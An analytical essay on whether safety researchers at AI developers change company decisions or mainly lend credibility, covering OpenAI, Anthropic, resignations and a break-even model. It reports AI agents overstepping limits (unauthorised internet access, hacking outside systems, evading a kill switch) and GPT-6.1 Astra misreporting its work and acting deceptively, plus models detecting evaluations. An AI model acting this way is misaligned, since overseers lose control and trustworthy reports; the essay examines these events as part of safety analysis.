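Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year and more thoroughly after three. It would ask whether its involvement had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. That was the right question, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing it in advance, but answering it impartially would have been difficult. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, then OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

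Karnofsky's formal share of power was substantial. When OpenAI listed its directors about a year later, he was one of four. A participant in the forum discussion said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish what any director changed. That is probably true, but the participant's description could also fit a director with no influence. A policy he drafted, or a vote he won against the other directors' first preference, would be better evidence of influence.

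### The board that dismissed Altman

By November 2023 Karnofsky had left the board and Toner had joined it. The directors dismissed Altman that month, but he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct had not required it.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the co-leader of its Superalignment team, voted to dismiss Altman and told him the news. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the staff then rebelled, Sutskever posted that he "deeply regretted" his part, and he and several of the other directors responsible left the board.

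OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Employees who threatened to resign would have taken with them much of what made the company valuable. Knowing the bylaws that autumn was therefore not enough to predict who would be running OpenAI a week later.

The episode is an imperfect test of decision rights over AI safety, though. The directors complained that Altman had not been candid with them. They weren't trying to stop a particular model, and they gave the staff very little explanation. A committee that postponed one release and published the test results behind its decision would ask much less of employees, who would only have to wait a few months. But the delay might still reduce the value of their shares, so the committee couldn't count on their support.

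### Superalignment

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had given safety researchers control over resources, a different form of influence. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike, announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Existing methods depended on human supervision, and Sutskever and Leike expected people to be unable to supervise such systems reliably.

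They wanted to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, to do much of the work. First they would develop training methods that used AI to help people judge difficult tasks. They would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally they would train misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the misalignment. They hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years, and OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period.

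About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that amount. It had a share of OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but their accounts largely agree with each other and with Leike's later public comments about struggling for computing power.

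OpenAI told the senators in 2024 that the pledge covered safety work across the company. This is partly consistent with the original announcement, in which Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. But they also wrote that the new effort was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted that existing work towards the 20%, it interpreted the pledge more broadly than the announcement justified.

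The missing timetable was at least as serious. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years, 20% every year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest at the end. Suppose a company had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, so that its pledge covered 20. It could provide one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth without breaking its promise. Waiting would also make the promise much easier to keep as the company's computing power grew. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, another forum post, cites growth of about 4.2 times a year in the computing power used for training. At that rate the company would have about 7,400 units after three years, and the final 17 would be less than 0.25% of its total.

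In December 2023 the team published a paper describing experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a stand-in for people trying to control an AI system smarter than they are. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power kept the team from doing more ambitious work.

Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so the team lost the only member with enough standing inside OpenAI to secure its share. Most sources said the shortage got worse after the crisis, while one said it had existed from the start. When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. The pledge still had more than three years to run, so outsiders could not have proved that OpenAI had broken it. If OpenAI had published quarterly figures, they could have seen the problem much earlier.

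### Was the team only for show?

Many people concluded that OpenAI had created the Superalignment team for publicity. One argument against this is that a company interested only in its image would have chosen something more noticeable. Few legislators had heard of Superalignment, and advertising or lobbying would have reached them more effectively. OpenAI also published specialised policy research, which seems an unlikely thing for a public relations department to fund. On this view, Sutskever, Leike and their allies wanted the team, while other leaders may have agreed because they believed in it, because they wanted the publicity, or as a compromise.

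This seems a better explanation than a plot, but the argument about publicity is weakened by the fact that legislators were not the only audience. The announcement ended with an invitation for machine learning researchers to apply, including those who had never worked on alignment, and a promise of a role in one of the world's most important technical problems. Those researchers were quite likely to have heard of Sutskever and Leike. The pledge of computing power could have impressed them even if legislators never read it.

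Critics also replied that what one group inside the company wants hardly matters if another group can overrule it whenever the two disagree. That is a good reason not to judge OpenAI by the sincerity of its safety researchers. In July 2023 they had enough influence to get a public pledge, but in the following months they couldn't get executives to approve their requests for chips. Kahn's sources don't establish whether executives refused because of commercial demand for the same chips or because they thought the experiments weren't worth the cost.

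### Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a better example of rules changing what a company does. It required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making it harder to trick Anthropic's models into ignoring their restrictions on certain dangerous subjects.

To achieve this, several departments with other priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into the product and run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions or whose harmless requests had been blocked. Because the goal was public and had the leadership's support, people who neglected it could expect someone to complain. Karnofsky worked on the policy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account is specific and he admits he is unsure whether the result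 was worth the effort. Outsiders can also test the filters themselves.

The policy also suggested that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some of the most demanding future ones, such as protecting its models from theft by state-level hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

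Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had led the work on the new version. Few safety researchers have described their own part in an important company decision so clearly.

He defended it partly by arguing that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements in time. Its leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability levels within two years. Securing models against state-backed hackers by then would have meant pausing development, potentially for years, while competitors carried on. Anthropic (2026) gave similar reasons, and added that the political climate had turned against regulation.

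Karnofsky also argued that the threat of a pause made it harder to assess risk honestly. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to decide that it isn't dangerous. He had felt this pressure himself, although he didn't think Anthropic had yet made an unreasonable judgement. This is a serious problem, but it would arise under any rule that costs a company a lot of money, including a law. Anthropic could have kept the pause requirement and let someone else judge the model. It has said that no well-established organisations exist for broad external review. Williams and Freund reply that it could do more to help create them.

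Other people objected more to the broken expectation than to the new policy. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had relied on it when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always presented these policies as a route to regulation, with escape clauses. Anthropic's policy did contain an escape clause, which the first version limited to an extreme emergency and the second broadened. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. The employees who had vouched for those commitments to outsiders had given the company credibility, and their colleagues later changed the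 commitments.

Another commenter raised Karnofsky's financial interest through his marriage to Anthropic's president. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but his own view, his household's finances and the company's commercial interest all favoured removing the pledge. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he could have saved it if he had wanted to, or whether Anthropic would have dropped it without him. The jailbreak filters are stronger evidence of influence, because they annoyed paying customers.

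The law may partly explain the new risk reports. Williams and Freund think the reports' contents are broadly consistent with what companies must already tell the authorities under California's SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes the reports on time and whether it quietly weakens the roadmap's goals. But Anthropic still chooses those goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires independent review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

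### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times in 2026, and each time its safety staff were only one possible cause. In early August it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Deepa Seetharaman reported that the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, had also led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company moved resources towards safety during this period.

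On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use. The framework, which Mądry's safety team had helped to write, seems to have affected when and how OpenAI released the model. It did not stop the release, which came less than a month after the slowdown began.

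Public pressure after the break-in gave OpenAI an obvious reason for caution, and it also had a voluntary federal review to get through. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested that more researchers would also have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of ethics had already gone. If Freedman is right, researchers can influence a company because it fears losing them, as OpenAI did when its staff demanded Altman's return. But Freedman is an outsider, and his claim is hard to check because people rarely announce that they would have resigned if things had gone differently.

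The pause in September had a clearer trigger. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The people who built the monitoring can fairly claim they gave executives the information they needed, but it isn't public who proposed the wider pause or whether anyone resisted it.

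Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. Outsiders can't watch a company train a model, so they mostly have to take its word for the dates and the repairs. A little independent evidence about the repairs comes from a separate pilot review earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

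### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence from 2026 that safety testing changed the company's plans. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In internal tests, the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes carried on without permission and was more deceptive than its predecessor, including about what work it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that researchers had flagged the behaviour before OpenAI abandoned the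 launch.

One would expect that sequence of events if safety staff had real influence. They tested the model and reported a problem, and the company gave up a planned release. The news also came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product.

Still, a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same choice. A business that pays for an AI agent wants it to do what the business has authorised and report the results honestly. OpenAI had also spent September disclosing that its agents had got into systems they weren't supposed to enter, and lawmakers were already demanding its records. Another incident, this time caused by a product with millions of users, could have been very expensive.

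The contrast with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much influence the safety staff had. OpenAI released a model with dangerous hacking abilities once it had added protections, but held back a later one that was worse at staying within its instructions. A safety researcher could defend both decisions, since a company can restrict access to a dangerous ability more easily than it can supervise a model that misreports its own actions, but a sales manager could defend them too. To separate the safety staff's influence from commercial motives, an outsider would need a case in which the staff objected to a model that customers liked, when OpenAI wasn't already in trouble.

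## What happens when researchers leave in protest

A safety researcher who objects to a company's plans and loses the argument can resign and say why. People who trusted the company partly because of that researcher then have a reason to trust it less. They may also learn how the company makes decisions it seldom discusses in public.

### Why a resignation can be stronger evidence than a hire

A researcher's resignation in protest can be stronger evidence about a developer than a researcher's decision to join. Joining usually brings more money and access to better models, and resigning means giving them up. A researcher who resigns also knows things about the company that a new recruit doesn't. And the company chooses whom to hire, but not who resigns or what they write afterwards. In the invented example from earlier, one protest resignation lowered an outsider's confidence that a company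 is careful from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than a famous hire justified.

That calculation concerned one researcher whom the outsider was already watching. A large developer has many employees, and the outsider hears about any who resign in protest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100 safety researchers. Each has a 1% chance of leaving in protest in a given year if the company is careful, and a 4% chance if it is careless. At least one will leave 63% of the time at a careful company (1 − 0.99^100) and 98% of the time at a careless one. News that somebody has resigned should then lower the outsider's confidence that the company is careful only from 50% to 39%. A similar problem applies to hiring, because a company that wants a famous name needs only one researcher to accept.

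The outsider can learn more by counting resignations, since the careful company loses one researcher a year on average and the careless one loses four. A resignation also means more if it comes from someone the outsider already had reason to watch, such as the head of a safety team.

### What they said and what they could show

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she and the company fell out over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and said it ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google says it accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. A resignation would mainly show outsiders what she thought of Google's conduct, while a firing would show how the company treated a researcher whose findings it disliked. Outsiders could still judge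 the research, because the paper came out the following year.

Few protest resignations have given outsiders better evidence than Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024. Outsiders had a reason to watch him because OpenAI had publicly named him as co-leader of its Superalignment team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported posts in which he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled for computing power. This complaint was specific enough for other people to confirm or deny, and several people familiar with the team later gave reporters a similar account.

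Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, was much less specific. He resigned in February 2026, saying he hoped to study poetry, and published the letter he had shared with his team. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, not only AI or bioweapons. He wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most", but he didn't say what they had set aside. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, so his opinion of a particular decision could have been very informative.

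Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had publicly promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Hitzig feared the company would soon abandon those promises for revenue. Any user can see whether the ads are labeled, but finding out whether they affect the answers would take careful testing.

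Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than the others. His post on X had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". But Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

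Coxon gave outsiders little evidence of misconduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure it was under. Most usefully, he said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them and think about it, which makes good test results less reassuring. Coxon wasn't known for safety work, so Anthropic lost no credibility borrowed from him when he left, but he did damage the company's own reputation for safety. He had joined partly because he believed Anthropic put safety first, and four months there had not persuaded him that this was enough.

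David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI got less attention than Coxon's, but his job was far more relevant. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and led the writing of safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his decision in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay that *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that this becomes too dangerous as models grow more capable, and that developers need layered protection like that in aviation and nuclear power, so that an ordinary human mistake can't "open a door to disaster" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*). He called for AI companies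 to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and said that before building significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is looking (both reproduced in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited as evidence the Hugging Face break-in and a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Outsiders already knew about the break-in, but he added an insider's judgement that such failures were typical of how OpenAI worked, and that changing its thinking from within was next to impossible because everything moved so fast. He also gave outsiders a reason to treat the safety reports more cautiously. His criticism of OpenAI's culture suggests that a company can publish a thorough report on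 a launch while the person responsible for it thinks the company is going too fast, though it doesn't imply that any of the 12 reports was false.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It added that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its conduct in September partly supports this. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, before any customer had used it. But the 11-day pause in training began only after an agent had got onto the internet, which is much closer to the habit Robinson was criticising.

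### Separating resignations from everything else

It is hard to say how much Leike's resignation damaged OpenAI's reputation, because it came during a fortnight of other bad news for the company. By 23 May 2024, Fortune (2024) was describing a company with a tarnished image whose prominent insiders were accusing it of abandoning its principles. But the public had also just learned about OpenAI's exit agreements, and the actor Scarlett Johansson had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers.

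His departure is more clearly connected to the official questions that followed. When five senators wrote to Altman that July, they asked about the computing power pledged to safety research and the agreements that kept former employees quiet. Both had become public controversies largely because of people who left. 80,000 Hours also cited the departures from the superalignment team when explaining why it had become more concerned about jobs at frontier companies. The news therefore reached potential recruits through an adviser many of them used, though we can't tell from this how many turned down a job.

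The effect on colleagues is sometimes easier to trace. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told OpenAI staff that the exit of Miles Brundage, who had led work on the company's readiness for highly capable AI, had spurred her decision to leave. OpenAI had dissolved his team after he resigned, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, so Campbell had lost both a close colleague and the team. Her case shows that one resignation can prompt another, so outsiders shouldn't treat every one as a separate judgment on the company.

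The attention Coxon received is easy to measure, though a view on X only means that a post appeared on somebody's screen. The headline of the 15 September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited him with propelling AI risk into the public eye. An earlier issue, *AISN #78*, had covered a summer of alarming news, including OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked outside companies and an open letter about controlling the pace of AI development. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who had recently read about AI agents breaking into real computers, and it might have sounded much less plausible a year earlier.

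Much of what a reader might credit to Coxon was also under way before he resigned. PBS reported that both companies had paused some evaluations during the summer while they added monitoring and guardrails. Casar had already complained about OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment the day after Coxon's posts, but it would have begun recruiting him earlier. Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development, which Altman and Elon Musk supported, came later in September. The resignation of one of his own employees may have made the proposal more urgent, but the break-ins had given him much the same reason to write it.

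A prominent resignation in a quieter month would help separate the effects, and the nearest example is February 2026. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* responded to the exits of Sharma and Hitzig by asking whether commercial pressures were starting to outweigh safety commitments. Two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its scaling policy. Karnofsky had been pushing for that change for about a year, so Sharma's letter didn't cause it, but the publicity evidently didn't prevent it. This suggests that a resignation has more effect when an incident has already worried people, though the comparison is rough because Sharma gave the public little to demand an answer about.

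Robinson's essay is too recent to assess in much depth. He was still getting national coverage a week later, when he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In its reply to the essay, OpenAI said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. It had agreed to outside evaluation and monitoring in the White House accord a few days earlier, so these look more like existing plans than concessions to Robinson.

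### Agreements that keep people quiet

A company can pay former employees not to criticise it, which stops them from withdrawing the credibility they gave it. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI threatened to take back shares from departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The shares were often most of what OpenAI had paid them. Those who signed were not allowed to say that the agreement existed. The practice dated to at least 2019, and the public learned of it only after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

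Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell an ordinary departure from one in which the researcher had sold their right to complain. In a hypothetical example, 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones each have one well-known researcher. At each kind of company, 20 of these researchers leave for personal reasons. Another 10 at careful companies and 40 at careless ones leave because they object to something. If all the objectors speak up, an outsider learns nothing about a company from a quiet departure, because there are 20 at each kind. If exit agreements silence half the objectors, there are 25 quiet departures from careful companies and 40 from careless ones. An outsider who knows about the agreements should then lower their confidence that a company is careful from 50% to 38% when its researcher leaves without comment, while an outsider who doesn't know about them will stay at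 50%.

Once people know that a company uses non-disparagement agreements, the agreements cast suspicion even on employees who left happily. A careful company therefore has a good reason to abolish them and to say so publicly. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. OpenAI kept its exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, and these make an employee's silence just as hard to interpret.

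Ordinary confidentiality rules apply even without such agreements. Mint reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information shortly before Robinson left. The company may have been right to dismiss them, but employees who want to support a protest with documents still have to consider the consequences. This partly explains why public resignations contain many general warnings and little new evidence.

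### Shares, successors and rivals

Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. If he had mainly wanted fame, he could have waited until November and had both the shares and the audience, so his timing is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right. He also criticised OpenAI, even though he still held shares in it. Other employees with the same worries may well have decided to wait for their shares, and outsiders never hear about them.

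Finding a successor quickly can limit the damage of a resignation. OpenAI already had successors for Johannes Heidecke, its safety chief, when he left in 2026. According to Gizmodo, Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, would lead the teams that had reported to him, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. A casual reader could conclude that nothing had changed. Jain does seem to have taken the job seriously, since she later explained why GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough to release. But outsiders who simply transferred their trust from Heidecke to her when OpenAI named her were guessing, because they didn't yet have that evidence.

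Frequent departures also make each one less noticeable. Gizmodo listed several earlier losses from OpenAI's safety work, including two dissolved teams and a former team leader who had resigned four days before Heidecke's exit. Robinson admitted in his essay that announcing his resignation had become "something of a cliché". A long series of protests should worry outsiders more than a single one, but they may be paying less attention by the end of it.

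Some researchers take their reputations to a competitor. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, in February 2025. Lilian Weng, another of OpenAI's safety leads, also joined Thinking Machines, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leike went to Anthropic, which gives people who respect him a reason to trust OpenAI less and Anthropic more. But his choice is mainly evidence about which of the two is better, and both could still be too careless. A regulator who sees him working at another frontier developer may worry less about the industry than his resignation alone would have justified.

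Coxon, by contrast, criticised both of his former employers and said he was leaving the industry, so neither company could use his departure to recruit from the other. He also urged other AI staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported.

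## When the credibility lent outweighs the influence gained

A safety researcher considering a job at a frontier developer can't know whether they will get a release delayed or end up resigning. But they can roughly estimate how much good they might do inside the company and how much harm their reputation might do outside it by giving the company credibility, then compare the two.

### A break-even calculation

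Let p be the chance that the researcher changes an important safety decision at the company, and let B be how much that change would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the researcher's presence changes a decision outside the company, for example by persuading a senator to drop a bill or an attorney general to close an inquiry, and let H be the risk reduction lost as a result. Counting only these two effects, taking the job does net harm when qH is greater than pB.

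Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who takes the job has a 5% chance (p) of changing the company's decision, and that the better decision would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points (B), say from 10% to 9.8%. The expected benefit, pB, is 0.01 points. If losing the bill would add 1 point of risk (H), the expected harm equals the expected benefit when there is a 1% chance (q) that the researcher's name causes the bill to fail. The researcher should therefore turn the job down if q is above 1%. The threshold is low because losing the bill would raise the risk five times as much as the better decision would lower it.

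The break-even value of q is pB divided by H. This table varies one number at a time and holds the others constant.

| Number changed | Low value | Break-even q | High value | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (5% in the example) | 1% | 0.2% | 20% | 4% |
| B (0.2 points) | 0.02 points | 0.1% | 2 points | 10% |
| H (1 point) | 0.1 points | 10% | 5 points | 0.2% |

Doubling p or B doubles the break-even q, and doubling H halves it. Since equal proportional changes in these numbers matter equally, the answer depends most on whichever number the researcher knows least about, which is probably q. A researcher can learn something about p by reading the contract and talking to people who have held similar jobs, but q depends on what legislators privately think. Underestimating q can also be a serious mistake. With the other numbers as in the example, the job does at most 0.01 points of expected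 good, when q is zero, but 0.09 points of net harm when q is 10%.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate closely and allow about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anybody makes an effort. An H of 1 point would then correspond to a law that moved the world about one sixty-eighth of the way from the worst case to the best. A serious AI law could plausibly do more, so H may be too low. But Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into plans that a leading company, or a small team inside one, could carry out, so on his view B may be too low as well.

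H is smaller if the researcher's presence only delays a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of how companies regulate themselves under pressure from activists and governments, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. If a law would have removed 1 point of risk evenly over ten years, a two-year delay loses 0.2 points and the break-even q rises to 5%. The loss is larger if most of the danger comes early. Christiano thinks there is a 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years, and on his timetable a two-year delay could lose much of the law's benefit.

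### Which reassurance counts as a cost

Only unearned credibility should count towards q. Officials have limited time, and if they correctly infer from a researcher's presence that one developer is careful, they can investigate another. In the earlier example, the harm comes from decisions that depended on the observer's 36 points of unearned confidence.

Even accurate trust in one company can lead to a bad decision about a law that covers all of them. Suppose a senator rightly concludes that one developer is careful and therefore votes against a bill that would also have bound four competitors. The senator has learned nothing about those competitors, and they haven't earned the same trust, so the lost vote still belongs in q.

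A researcher's presence can also make a good law more likely. Saunders and Kokotajlo supported SB 1047 as former OpenAI employees, and California's leaders would have had less reason to listen to them if they had never worked there. Researchers who are really willing to give this kind of support can subtract something from qH for it, though giving it is harder than intending to.

### What the formula leaves out

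The formula has no term for the researcher's effect on AI progress. *What just happened?*, a post on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". In the example, a researcher whose work brings dangerous models forward enough to add 0.01 points of risk cancels the whole expected benefit, even if their name never influences anybody.

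The formula also compares the job with doing nothing, but most prominent researchers have other good options. Suppose the researcher could have stayed in government and reduced risk by an expected 0.008 points by testing models. The company job then reduces risk by only 0.002 points more, and the break-even q falls from 1% to 0.2%.

The company can also recruit someone else. In the earlier example of ten suitable researchers, each was 20% likely to join a careless company. If one refuses, there is still an 86.6% chance that at least one of the other nine accepts. If that person is just as well known, the refusal prevents only 13.4% of the harm to outside decisions. Refusing also gives up less influence, because the replacement might change some decisions. If the replacement's p is 3%, refusing lowers the chance of a better decision by about 2.4 percentage points instead of 5. Putting both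 effects into the formula raises the break-even q to about 3.6%. This calculation assumes nine equally well-known colleagues, but someone like Christiano has few substitutes.

Correlated choices are harder to deal with. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to news of companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2019), Malhotra suggested that companies may do more than the law requires partly to get this effect.

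The comparison is loose, because an environmental programme commits a company to doing something and a hire may not. But suppose safety hires work the same way, and a bill worth 1 point is safe unless all five developers employ a respected safety researcher, in which case it has a 20% chance of failing. Four researchers can take jobs without affecting the bill, and each expects to do 0.01 points of good. If a fifth reasons as they did and joins the last company, the combined expected effect of all five is 0.05 points of good and 0.2 points of harm. This can happen without anyone being foolish or greedy, if each researcher applies the formula separately and assumes that the others' choices have nothing to do with their own.

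### The argument that safety jobs are mostly cover

Some critics think p is so low, and the side effects so bad, that almost nobody should take these jobs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind cannot catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Managers under competitive pressure can also move researchers to work they did not agree to do. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products, and looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

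Ellen compared such jobs to ceremonial ones. He would rather companies left these posts empty and told the public bluntly that they were scaling recklessly. He made an exception for employees who could narrow what a system is for, since other industries usually decide how, where and by whom a machine will be used before they build it. But he didn't expect the companies' leaders to allow this, because they want to sell one system to everyone for every purpose.

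Derek Shiller replied under the post that it was far from obvious that the research was ceremonial, and that even a ceremonial job might do some good. The researcher could keep track of what the company was doing, worry the capability researchers over lunch, leave a paper trail of objections, and be in place if the company's politics changed. The researcher could also become a whistleblower, which an outsider can't do. Remmelt called this the crux. If some employees exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that safety researchers inside these companies did more good than harm.

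Three months later, Kokotajlo helped expose OpenAI's exit agreements by refusing to sign one. This counts somewhat in favour of jobs inside AI developers, although he exposed a practice in employment contracts and Ellen had asked about engineering.

Joe Rogero, who always advises software engineers against working at a frontier developer, is more pessimistic about whistleblowing. He expects companies to share their most alarming information only with senior staff. A whistleblower probably gets only one chance, since the company can then move them away from sensitive work. Evidence that seems damning to an expert may also leave a legislator unsure, which tempts the expert to wait for clearer evidence until it is too late. Rogero also thinks that most safety work at these companies either makes the next model more useful or serves as an excuse for further scaling, even when the researchers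 mean well.

These arguments are strong against a junior recruit's plan to join and sound the alarm, but weaker against a prominent researcher who arrives with a committee seat, better access and an audience that will listen. Unfortunately, that researcher's name also reassures people most, so fame tends to raise both p and q.

One of Rogero's critics accused him of fatalism, arguing that if developers have even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, one person who raised it to 20.01% would have accomplished something incredible. That gain of 0.01 percentage points, the same size as pB in the example, is a lot for one career. But a slight acceleration of AI progress, or a 1% chance of losing a good law, could cancel it. Another participant similarly argued that a faster company leaves less time for alignment researchers elsewhere.

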